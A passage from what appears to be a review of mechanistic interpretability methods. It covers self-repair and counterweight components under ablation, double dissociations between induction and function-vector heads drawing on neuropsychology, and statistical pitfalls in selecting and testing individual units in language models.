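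Rushing and Nanda then studied individual heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's score when a head is removed, minus the change in that head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete, and the amount for a single head varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

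Rushing and Nanda traced part of the self-repair to the normalisation step, which offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, a figure they treat as a rough indication. Another part came from small sets of neurons that had been cancelling the head's output and cancelled less of it once the head was gone. These neurons differed from prompt to prompt, and Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation. *Copy Suppression* (2023) also found more than one mechanism in GPT-2's name task. Two heads that normally push down the score of the right name explained 39% of the self-repair, and the backup heads worked differently.

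Rushing and Nanda mention anecdotally that self-repair does not seem to occur for induction heads. If they are right, redundancy is the more likely explanation for the weak GPT-2 results.

### When a counterweight looks like a repair

A fixed rule can produce the same measurement as the response to damage that the word "repair" implies. Suppose a core component adds 4 to the score of the right answer, and a later unit always adds minus a quarter of whatever the core writes. In the intact network the later unit adds −1, so the total is 3. If we remove the core, the later unit's contribution also goes to zero, and the score falls by 3. The core's direct effect was 4, so the formula gives a self-repair of 1, even though nothing has taken over the core's job.

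A real backup, such as a unit that adds 1 only when the core's output falls below 1, could give the same result.

| Core writes | Counterweight adds | Total with counterweight | Backup adds | Total with backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Removing the core causes a drop of 3 in both networks, and self-repair is 1 in both. The networks differ in the middle row, where the core is at half strength. There the counterweight has already moved halfway, while the backup has not moved. In this example we could also compare the two units in the intact network, but a real unit also responds to other inputs, so we can't tell from its normal output how it depends on the core.

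Opposition between components is common in undamaged networks. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. When they scaled the earlier layer's contribution from zero to twice its normal size, the next layer's opposition changed almost linearly. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern, so it can't fully explain self-repair, which researchers first saw in GPT-2.

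### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested the counterweight explanation by weakening a core's signal in steps. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed in one detail and had the opposite answer. In every model, the core was one or two neurons that carried a little over half of the total effect on the verdict.

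Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is $m = (a + a')/2$, and their contrast is $\Delta = a' - a$. If a researcher overwrites the activation with a value $v$, the dose is

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose the activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so $m = 4$ and $\Delta = -4$. Leaving the activation at 6 gives a dose of +1, the intact model. Setting it to 4 gives 0, which favours neither answer, and setting it to 2 gives −1, a full swap to the partner's value. Setting it to 0 gives −2. Zeroing this neuron therefore does more than remove its signal, because it moves the activation 1.5 times as far towards the opposite answer as the swap does.

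Replacing the activation with an average is no safer. If the neuron's average over the whole dataset is 5, using that value here gives a dose of +0.5, but for another pair, with activations of 4.2 and 3.8, it gives a dose of +5. A resampled value gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on whether it came from a true or a false statement. In all three standard methods, the dose depends on the data and differs from pair to pair, which could account for some of the noise in earlier measurements of self-repair.

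The team next examined later neurons and other directions whose outputs favoured or suppressed words to do with truth and falsity. At each dose, they replaced a direction's activation with its value on the partner statement and recorded how much support for the right verdict this removed. They proposed that this contribution, $E$, follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

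"Own" is the direction's contribution when the core favours neither answer, and $\gamma$ is the strength of its link to the core. A direction with a negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight, and one with a positive $\gamma$ is a relay, which passes on the core's signal. For one neuron in the Qwen model, own is −1.79 and $\gamma$ is −1.16. The line puts its contribution at −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 at dose 0 and −0.63 after a full swap, so the neuron opposes the right verdict less as the core's support for that verdict weakens.

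Ahmad and colleagues count 68 of the 81 directions that the core could influence as following the law, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. A direction had to have a slope reliably different from zero to qualify, but that alone does not show that the relationship is linear. To test linearity, the team fitted a line for each direction to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained from 65% of the variance in Mistral to 91% in Llama at these new doses.

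These predictions lie between doses the team had already measured, so any smooth curve might predict the responses well. A curve with one bend fitted better than the straight line, though the bend was small. Beyond a full swap, the response levels off and the straight lines no longer fit. Ahmad and colleagues therefore claim only that the response is smooth and roughly linear within the normal range.

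Each measurement is an average over several hundred pairs, so it could also change gradually if a unit switched on abruptly but at a different dose for each pair. Sudden gains in many separate skills average out to a smooth loss curve in the same way.

The name "counterweight" also covers units that look quite different in the intact model. For one Mistral neuron, own is +0.095 and $\gamma$ is −0.093, so it contributes almost nothing normally and about +0.19 after a full swap. Ahmad and colleagues would say that its link to the core already existed in the intact model. We could equally call it a backup that becomes active gradually.

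### The same test on GPT-2's name task

The team ran a second test on a circuit that other researchers had mapped in GPT-2 small. They took two of its name movers as the core and examined the circuit's ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five that the original study had labelled backups. The main head in *Copy Suppression* was the strongest, with a slope seven times as steep as any other.

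Two of the remaining heads barely responded. The third had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the team held the copy-suppression head at its swapped value along with the core. That suggests the curve came from one later head influencing another. The results for individual heads are less secure, because when the team left the intact model's measurements out of the fit, two of the seven no longer qualified and a head that the core cannot influence now qualified.

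These experiments make it hard to treat self-repair as proof that a network has backup components that act only when others fail. On two tasks, many of the components that seem to compensate were already responding to the core's signal within its normal range. The evidence is narrower than the paper's claim to have found the one explanation of self-repair. It covers only true-or-false verdicts and the name task, read at a single position in the text. The team did not retest the Chinchilla model or study induction heads, and they chose most of their directions by the words those directions make more likely. They also acknowledge that some components could respond only after an ablation, which their results do not rule out.

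The results also do not rule out a larger role for normalisation. It explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases Ahmad and colleagues checked, but they swapped the core's value instead of deleting it, and a swap does not necessarily shrink the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30% for deletions may still be about right.

### What a null result and a large effect allow

If removing a component changes nothing, the network can produce the behaviour without it while everything else stays in place. Saldaña Ulloa's result for GPT-2 means the model can copy without its strongest induction head. To show that it can copy without any induction heads, researchers would have to remove all of them at once and compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random heads. They can also measure a component's direct effect. If the direct effect is large but removing the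 component does no harm, something else is offsetting the loss, and the component may contribute a lot in the intact network.

If switching off a component has a large effect, the trained network depends on something in that component's output, as long as switching off random components has a much smaller effect and the result holds for more than one way of replacing the output. The component might compute the answer, supply a constant that later layers rely on, or serve many behaviours, and the effect alone doesn't show which. It therefore helps to measure a second behaviour that should be unaffected.

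Ablation can also misstate how much a component contributes. In the counterweight example, removing the core lowers the output by 3, although the core writes 4. Zero ablation can also overstate the contribution, if writing 0 pushes the network outside the conditions of normal use. Turning a component down in steps, within its normal range, gives a better estimate of how much the behaviour depends on it than deleting it does.

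## Double dissociation: telling two mechanisms apart

Removing one component and measuring one behaviour can't distinguish two mechanisms that may both contribute to in-context learning. Neuropsychologists faced the same problem in patients with brain damage, so they compared the effects of two kinds of damage on two tasks.

### Two kinds of damage and two tasks

Damage to the brain's temporal lobes makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. If touch is unaffected, the temporal lobes might be specialised for vision, or sight might simply be more vulnerable to that damage than touch. Hans-Lukas Teuber recognised the second possibility in 1955, as Davies explains in *Double Dissociation*. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) give an everyday example in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*. Someone with a damaged knee may walk normally but be unable to run, because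 running demands more of the knee, although walking needs it too.

A pattern like this, with one ability impaired and another spared, is a single dissociation. Teuber also wanted a second patient with damage elsewhere and the reverse pattern, and he called the combination a double dissociation. The invented scores below show a double dissociation between two groups of attention heads in a language model.

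| Accuracy (%) | Copying nonsense | Translating |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 90 | 90 |
| Group A removed | 30 | 85 |
| Group B removed | 85 | 40 |

The third row makes it unlikely that copying nonsense is just the more fragile ability, because there translation gets worse and copying survives. The first two rows alone would not rule that out.

Some reversals are less informative. Suppose a model uses one mechanism for both tasks, and researchers damage it lightly in one copy of the model and heavily in another.

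| Accuracy (%) | Copying nonsense | Translating |
|---|---|---|
| Light damage | 85 | 60 |
| Heavy damage | 10 | 30 |

One model scores higher on copying than on translation and the other does the reverse, yet all four scores come from the same mechanism. This can happen because copying withstands light damage and then collapses, while translation declines steadily. Neuropsychologists call this a resource artefact. To rule it out, they compare the two models on each task by reading down the table's columns. In the first table, the model without group A is worse at copying than the model without group B, but better at translating. Different amounts of damage to a single mechanism can't produce that cross-over, provided that more damage never improves either score.

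That condition can fail in neural networks, where removing random heads sometimes raises a score. A double dissociation therefore needs the same comparison with random damage as any other ablation.

### Induction heads against function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt made this kind of comparison in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights: seven Pythia models, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2. They ranked every attention head in each model by two scores. The induction score measures attention on repeated random tokens, and the function-vector score measures how well a head's output can restore a task when the prompt is garbled.

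Take the task of giving antonyms. The researchers first average a head's output over normal antonym prompts. They then shuffle the answers in a prompt, so that "hot" goes with "small" and "big" with "cold", and ask for the antonym of "tall". Finally, they overwrite the head's output with the saved average and see whether "short" becomes more likely:

$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

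Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar{a}^{\,t}$ is head $a$'s average output on task $t$, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability of the right answer $y$. If the probability of "short" rises from 5% to 20%, the head's score on that prompt is 0.15. The final score is the average over many tasks, with 100 prompts per task.

The team randomly split 37 existing tasks into 26 for scoring heads and 11 for evaluation, to avoid testing heads on the tasks used to select them. They also added eight new tasks to the evaluation set, bringing it to 19.

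The team treated the top 2% of heads on each score as the induction heads and function-vector heads, which is about 20 of the 1,024 heads in the largest models. Seven of the 12 models had no head in both groups, and in the rest the overlap was 5–15%. But in four of the models 2% comes to three heads or fewer, and groups that small could easily fail to overlap by chance. Function-vector heads tended to be in slightly deeper layers.

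Although the groups were mostly separate, the scores were related. In most models, the top heads on one score were at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other. This creates a confound, because removing the heads with the highest induction scores also removes some that carry information about the task.

In its first ablations, the team did not control for overlap between function-vector heads and induction heads. It removed 1–20% of a model's heads by replacing their outputs with their averages. Few-shot accuracy fell most when the team removed function-vector heads, but removing induction heads also did more harm than removing random ones. The two effects became more similar as more heads were removed, which could be just because the two lists increasingly contained the same heads.

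In the second round, they added an exclusion step. When removing induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by function-vector score and took the next one on the list. When removing function-vector heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by induction score.

| Model size | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million weights | The two kinds of head matter about equally | Neither kind matters much more than random heads |
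| Above 345 million | Function-vector heads matter more, and the gap grows with size | Induction heads matter more, but the gap shrinks with size |

In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads in this way reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads, but removing function-vector heads still reduced it a lot. The general result also held when the team replaced a head's output with zeros or with the output of another head.

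This is a crossed pattern, at least in the middle of the size range. Each comparison stays within one measure, so accuracy and loss don't have to be converted to a common scale. In the largest models the pattern moves closer to a single dissociation, because function-vector heads become more important for few-shot accuracy while the advantage of induction heads on token-loss difference shrinks. The evidence that function-vector heads matter for few-shot tasks is therefore firmer than the evidence that induction heads have a separate role.

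A further test supports the account of what function-vector heads do. The team added up the average outputs of the top function-vector heads for a task and inserted the total into a model reading a shuffled prompt. This restored most of the accuracy lost through shuffling in most of the models, but not in the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model.

The way the heads were selected somewhat favors function-vector heads. A head's function-vector score measures how much it raises the probability of right answers in few-shot prompts, and the heads were then compared on few-shot accuracy, with different tasks but the same format. A head's induction score depends only on where it attends on random tokens, whether or not its output affects anything. This bias can't easily explain why removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random ones, or why the ranking of the two kinds of head reversed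 on token-loss difference.

The exclusion step also leaves in place any head that scores highly on both measures, so the experiment can't show whether induction in those heads contributes to few-shot learning.

### Function-vector heads that began as induction heads

The training histories of the Pythia models suggest why the scores are related. Induction heads emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector scores began to rise around step 16,000 and were still rising gradually at the end. Yin and Steinhardt tracked individual heads and found that many of the strongest function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, comparable to those of the specialised induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction.

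Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, long before the function-vector scores rose sharply. Taken alone, these curves could well suggest that induction heads caused the improvement. The ablations, however, were done on the finished models, which may no longer use whatever mechanism produced the first gains.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations and prefer the one in which a head first learns induction, a simpler copying job, then replaces it with a more effective way of representing the task. This fits the one-way change but doesn't explain why some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout.

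In the other explanation, these heads keep performing induction but also take on other work, which spreads their attention and lowers their measured induction score. If few-shot learning depended on this combination, function-vector heads without significant induction scores should matter less, but removing them did substantial harm.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop. HAPAX suppressed copying during training with little effect on abstractive few-shot tasks, which suggests that at least the ability to do these tasks doesn't need a strong induction stage.

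### Larger effects in Llama-3 and InternLM2

A year earlier, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix matching on random tokens and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, which is stricter than choosing them from the whole network.

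Many of their tasks used invented labels, so the model had to learn the rule from the prompt. In one task, sequences such as "X H X H" were labeled Foo and random letters were labeled Bar. In another, a fruit followed by an animal was Foo, and a piece of furniture followed by a profession was Bar. Guessing gives 50% on both tasks. The scores below are for prompts with ten examples.

| Model and task | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random |
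|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

Removing about ten heads (1%) from Llama-3-8B lowered its score on the repeated-letters task by about 32 points, which is the widely quoted figure. Removing 1% of the heads from InternLM2-20B lowered its score by at most 18.2 points on any task.

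Crosbie and Shutova also tested ordinary language tasks, measuring how much ten examples improved a model's accuracy over no examples. When Llama-3-8B had to judge whether sentences were subjective, removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores cut this benefit by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On a few tasks, such as hate-speech detection in Llama-3-8B, the targeted ablation did not do considerably more harm than the random one.

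In a further experiment, they left the heads in place but kept them from attending to tokens that had followed tokens of the same kind as the current one. Llama-3-8B did nearly as badly as when it lost the heads, and InternLM2-20B did worse. This is good evidence that the attention pattern matters, and that the damage doesn't come merely from losing a constant part of the heads' output.

Model size can't explain why Crosbie and Shutova's results disagree with Yin and Steinhardt's. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered less as models grew, and both of Crosbie and Shutova's models are larger than any of theirs. The missing exclusion step is a more plausible explanation. Crosbie and Shutova removed the heads with the highest induction scores regardless of what else those heads did, and Yin and Steinhardt also found an effect in their first round of ablations, before they added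 exclusion.

The tasks probably matter too. Foo and Bar both appear many times in the prompt, so a head can supply the answer by copying, but literal induction wouldn't select the right label. At the colon before the missing label, a head doing literal induction would attend to the labels after every earlier colon, both Foo and Bar. In an example from Crosbie and Shutova, the head with the highest score attended mainly to the right label. It must have been using information about which earlier examples resembled the new one, which a score based on random tokens doesn't measure.

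Crosbie and Shutova point out that removing some heads can't show whether those heads are the only mechanism involved. Their results and Yin and Steinhardt's could both be right if the important heads in Llama-3-8B score highly on both measures. Repeating the Llama-3 experiment with the top function-vector heads left in place would show how much of the 32-point drop remains.

### Copying tokens and copying words

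The term "induction head" may cover more than one mechanism. Feucht and colleagues borrowed the idea that people read by two routes, one that turns letters into sounds and another that goes directly from a written word to its meaning. After a brain injury, one patient read "canary" aloud as "parrot". He could still reach the word's meaning but not its sound or spelling. The team looked for two similar routes in language models, one that copies tokens and one that copies whole words.

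They found the heads for each kind of copying by moving a head's output from one prompt to another. Suppose the tokenizer splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". They took a head's output at the point where a model was about to repeat the word, and inserted it at the same point in a prompt where the word had not occurred before. If this made "ax" more likely after "w", the head had probably carried the whole word and not just its first token. They used this effect to score heads for concept copying. To score heads for token copying, they used random tokens and measured the effect on the very next token.

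The two rankings had little overlap. When Llama-2-7B was about to repeat "windowpane", its token heads attended to "window" and its concept heads to "ane", the end of the word.

The team then removed the top heads in each ranking and gave the models lists to complete. A prompt might contain ten foreign words followed by their English translations, or a list of random tokens to repeat. The results for Llama-2-7B were close to the textbook pattern:

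| | Repeating random tokens | Translations, synonyms and antonyms | Repeating English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token heads removed | Fails | Largely unaffected | Largely unaffected |
| Concept heads removed | Largely unaffected | Gets worse | Largely unaffected |

Two parallel routes would produce the results in the last column, since either can repeat an English word. They are weaker evidence than the crossed part of the table, because English words may simply be easy to repeat.

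Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly. In Pythia-6.9B, removing concept heads had the expected effect but the results for token heads were less clear, so only half of the double dissociation is well supported in that model. The separation was weaker but still present when the team used only single-token words.

With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7B no longer copied a sentence from a novel exactly. It wrote "comments on his lines" for "comments to his lines", moved some phrases and dropped others, but kept most of the meaning. Llama-3-8B, asked to copy a short Python loop, produced a more compact form of the same code. A general loss of ability would more likely produce errors unrelated to the original.

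Feucht and colleagues also separated concept heads from function-vector heads without damaging the model. They took the outputs of concept heads from a prompt translating a Spanish word into Italian and inserted them into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model tended to give the Spanish word's meaning, but in Chinese. When they transplanted the outputs of function-vector heads between translation prompts, the meaning stayed the same and the output language changed. This is also a crossed pattern. A difference in difficulty can't easily explain it, because each transplant changed a specific part of the answer and left the other part alone.

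The separation between these heads is incomplete, however. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score also had the highest function-vector score. Yin and Steinhardt tested one of these models, Llama 2, so removing its function-vector heads may also have damaged concept copying. They chose induction heads by attention on random tokens, so their negative result applies mainly to token copying. It is only weak evidence about the broader hypothesis of Olsson and colleagues, which included heads that match and copy similar items. Feucht and colleagues suggest that concept heads may be more relevant to in-context learning in general.

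### Crossed patterns from a single network

Neuropsychologists often took a double dissociation as evidence for separate modules, components that contribute somewhat independently to what the whole system does. In 1995 David Plaut showed that damage to a single neural network could produce a double dissociation.

Plaut's network went from a word's spelling to its meaning, and concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, explain that concrete words therefore made better use of feedback connections that refined the meaning, while abstract words depended more on the connections leading from spelling. Damage to the feedback connections mainly impaired concrete words, and damage to the connections from spelling mainly impaired abstract words. Real patients show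 the same contrast. One read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, and another read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words. The network had no separate modules for concrete and abstract words, although an observer might infer them from the effects of damage.

Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, thinks this is mostly a dispute about the word "module". The two sets of connections contributed differently to the two kinds of word, so damaging them had different effects. His own simulations suggest that a double dissociation is much harder to get from damage throughout one large network whose parts all contribute to the same tasks. Small networks can produce a double dissociation by accident, because a single unit may matter so much for a few items that it acts as a module.

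Chance and selection can also create the pattern. Malharin and colleagues trained ten simple networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each and removed random connections between spelling and meaning. Most of the 100 copies became worse at abstract words than at concrete ones, but at every level of damage some showed the reverse. A researcher who tested one copy of each kind would find a double dissociation, even though the damage was to the same set of connections. Many of these differences were small, and the researchers counted any network that was worse at one type of word. Juola and Plunkett's *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* similarly describes apparent double dissociations in one network as the two tails of a bell curve.

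In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater objects that even a perfect double dissociation doesn't show how much two systems share. One person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, but people don't have separate digestive systems for the two foods. He also describes how backups can produce a double dissociation between tasks that normally use the same parts of the body. People normally stand up and use their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone with an injured right hand can still pick fruit with the left but can't write well, while someone with injured legs can write sitting down but can't reach the fruit.

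This example closely resembles the situation in transformers, where other components often compensate for a missing head. Perhaps induction heads contribute to few-shot learning in an intact model, but other components can compensate when researchers remove them and can't compensate for the loss of function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt removed up to 20% of heads at once, which leaves few induction heads to substitute for one another, but other kinds of components might still compensate.

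Dunn and Kirsner, who discuss the problem in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003), had earlier proposed a stricter pattern, the reversed association, in which two scores rise together between one pair of conditions and move in opposite directions between another pair. Kadlec and van Rooij explain in *Beyond Existence* why this pattern shows that there are at least two processes. If both scores depended on a single process $p$, and each always moved in one direction as $p$ increased, then one score would always rise, or always fall, as the other rose, and a reversed association would be impossible.

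A reversed association, in which two scores move together over one range and in opposite directions over another, doesn't show that the underlying processes are independent. Suppose one score is $p_1 + p_2$ and the other is $p_2$, and that $p_2 = -p_1^2$. As $p_1$ increases from 0, the first score, which equals $p_1 - p_1^2$, rises until $p_1$ reaches 0.5 and then falls, while the second falls throughout. The scores move in opposite directions and then together, even though $p_1$ completely determines $p_2$.

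### Treating the pattern as evidence

Defenders of the method accept much of this. Shallice (1991), in *Precis of- From neuropsychology to mental structure*, recommends "strong" and "classical" dissociations to reduce the risk of artefacts. In a strong dissociation, a patient does far better on one task than on the other. In a classical one, the better score is also within the normal range. Many of the small differences in Malharin and colleagues' networks would not meet these standards. Shallice himself lists systems without modules that could produce a double dissociation. For instance, two patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field show one, but nobody thinks each part of the field has its own module.

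Davies argues that a double dissociation supports separate components when they explain the results better than the alternatives do, and that it was never supposed to prove anything by logic alone. His best example is the leading theory of memory in the 1960s, which held that information reaches long-term memory by passing through short-term memory. This could explain HM, a patient who could repeat a string of digits but couldn't form new long-term memories. But it couldn't explain KF, who struggled to repeat even two digits and still learned new material normally. Researchers could reject the theory without showing that the two kinds of memory shared nothing.

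The same reasoning applies to the transformer results. If function-vector heads relied on the output of induction heads in the trained network, removing induction heads should ruin few-shot accuracy. In models with more than a billion weights, removing them reduced accuracy no more than removing random heads did. This is strong evidence against a simple chain from induction heads to function-vector heads, although the heads that Yin and Steinhardt protected from removal could still link the two.

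Researchers who study networks also have advantages that neuropsychologists lack. They can choose where to do the damage, repeat it on the same network and average over thousands of prompts, so they don't have to rely on two unusual patients. They can transplant a head's output as well as remove it. But these methods don't show that each group of heads has a complete mechanism to itself, since all the heads read from and write to the same residual stream and share the MLPs. The results of Yin and Steinhardt and of Feucht and colleagues support the weaker claim that some groups of heads contribute much more to one task than to another.

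## Studying a few selected units

The experiments on groups of heads compared what each group contributes to a task. Recording a single unit's activity shows what it responds to, but a large model has too many units to study them all this way. Researchers have to pick some, and how they pick limits what they can conclude.

### Ways of choosing

| Basis for choosing | What researchers do | What they usually infer |
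|---|---|---|
| Strongest inputs | Read the passages on which a unit is most active and look for a common theme | The unit detects that theme |
| Selectivity | Score how much a unit prefers one category to the others | The unit represents that category |
| Contrast | Compare a unit's activity on two kinds of text | The unit helps process whatever distinguishes the two |
| Effect on output | See which tokens the unit makes more likely, or what changes when they ablate it | The unit contributes to the behaviour |

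Only the last method looks at what a unit does to the rest of the network. The others look at what makes it active.

A common selectivity index for image classifiers comes from *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* by Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018):

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

$\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all the other classes. If activations are never negative, the index runs from 0 (no preference) to 1 (active for one class only). A unit that averages 0.9 on cats, 0.3 on dogs, 0.2 on cars and 0.1 on boats has $\mu_{-\max} = 0.2$, so its index is 0.7 / 1.1, or about 0.64.

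The index can miss useful information. A unit that averages 0.9 on both cats and dogs and 0 on both cars and boats scores only 0.5, although it separates animals from vehicles perfectly. The index also ignores scale. If we divide all of the first unit's activations by a hundred, it still scores 0.64, though its output may now be too weak to affect anything.

Researchers often compare a unit's averages on two kinds of text using a $t$ statistic, which divides the difference between the averages by its standard error. A large $t$ is strong evidence that a difference exists, but the difference itself may be small. If a unit averages 1.2 on questions and 1.0 on statements, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each, then 100 examples of each kind give a $t$ of about 2.8. With 10,000 examples of each, the same difference gives a $t$ of about 28.

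### Passing by chance

If a researcher tests all 1,024 heads of a model for a preference for questions at the 5% significance level, about 51 will pass even if none has such a preference. If 20 heads do have one and the test detects 16 of them, about 50 others will still pass by chance, so about three-quarters of the heads that pass will have no real preference.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares interpretability to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs, because the analyses did not correct for the number of spots tested. The paper argues that interpretability has the same problem, and that several of its methods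 produce plausible explanations even of untrained networks.

One correction is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 1,024 heads, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.00005. If none of the heads had real preferences, about one study in twenty would still report a false discovery. Another correction is to choose units on one dataset and test them on a second. Of the 51 heads that passed by chance, only two or three would pass again at the 5% level.

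A second dataset also corrects the size of the effect. If none of 1,024 heads has a preference, the highest score will still typically be about 3.2 standard errors above zero, because it is the highest of so many. On new data, that head's expected score is zero. Méloux and colleagues list selecting and measuring an effect on the same data among the errors that inflated brain-imaging results. Some studies picked brain regions for their correlation with behaviour, then reported the correlation from the same data. Yin and Steinhardt avoided this error by scoring heads on one set of tasks and evaluating them on another.

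Many studies skip the significance test and take the top 1% or 2% of units. This always produces a group, whether or not the network contains anything special, so the evidence has to come from testing that group.

### Responding and mattering

Morcos and colleagues tested whether a network's most selective units matter most to its accuracy. They trained several kinds of image classifier, ablated units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity with the resulting drop in accuracy. They found little or no relationship, and units with no obvious meaning mattered about as much as units that clearly responded most to one class.

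Overall accuracy may be the wrong thing to measure, though. In a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, a unit could be indispensable for recognising just one class, and removing it would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that selectivity predicts overall damage poorly, but found that it helps predict the damage to individual classes. The poor prediction of overall damage therefore doesn't show that selective units are unimportant.

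Ablating one unit can't show whether networks need selectivity at all, since all the other selective units remain in place. Leavitt and Morcos (2021), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, instead added the average selectivity index to the training loss, which let them raise or lower selectivity throughout a network. In one network trained on the CIFAR-10 image set, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no effect on accuracy, while cutting it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Reducing selectivity in a different network, trained on Tiny ImageNet, raised accuracy by more than two points. Increasing selectivity made every model they tried perform worse. Because the penalty applies to single units, a network can still represent classes in combinations of units, so these experiments are evidence against the importance of selective units but not of class information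 in general.

In *On the Special Role of Class-Selective Neurons in Early Training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated why ordinary training produces selective neurons if networks can do without them. In 50-layer networks learning to classify ImageNet photographs, these neurons appeared during the first few passes through the data, then receded quickly but not completely. Ablating them during that early period harmed the network. Suppressing selectivity early in training also damaged the final network, whereas suppressing it later made little difference.

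These neurons are therefore among the structures that a network needs during training but not afterward. Ranadive and colleagues suspect that the neurons offer a simple, nearly linear shortcut at the start of training, but they don't know how that helps the network later.

Similar problems occur in language models. An experiment published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's venue for interpretability research, used ten groups of three to five features, which are learned directions in activation space. The features in a group had similar-looking descriptions, but only one of them changed the model's response to a given prompt when researchers multiplied it by a negative number. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features all looked related to blue, judging by the tokens they made more likely, but closer inspection showed that one was not specific to blue.

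### Borrowing the localizer from brain imaging

The exact location of language areas varies from person to person, so neuroscientists find them in each volunteer with a short preliminary test called a localizer. They compare brain activity when the volunteer reads sentences and when the volunteer reads strings of made-up words, then keep the spots that respond more to sentences.

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied the same contrast to 18 language models. They picked out the units most selective for sentences, at most 1% of the total, where a unit is one number in a layer's output vector. Ablating these units severely damaged the models' performance on language tests, while ablating the same number of random units did not. This is much stronger evidence than selectivity alone, and the agreement across 18 models makes a chance result unlikely.

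It is less clear that the units are specialised for language. Made-up words usually break into more and rarer tokens than sentences do, and the model predicts them less well, so a unit that tracks predictability would also pass the test. If the chosen units tend to have larger outputs or sit in more fragile layers, random units are a lenient comparison, and random units matched for both would be a better control. Every task reaches a language model as text, so damage to language units could lower almost any score. To show specialisation, researchers need a double dissociation.

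The team also tried localizers for other abilities. One compared stories about people's false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, a standard contrast for social reasoning. Another compared harder with easier problems. They found specialised units in only some of the models.

A later study by some of the same researchers, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks in Language Models* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), casts more doubt on the extension. It tested 11 language models and five models that also take images. Ablating units with low activation sometimes did more harm than ablating those the localizer had selected. Ablating units from the mathematics localizer often impaired social reasoning more than ablating units from the social one. The researchers questioned the causal relevance of such localizers. The study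 did not retest the contrast between sentences and made-up words, so the original language result stands, but a clear contrast in activity evidently does not guarantee that the selected units perform the corresponding task.

### When the theme depends on the dataset

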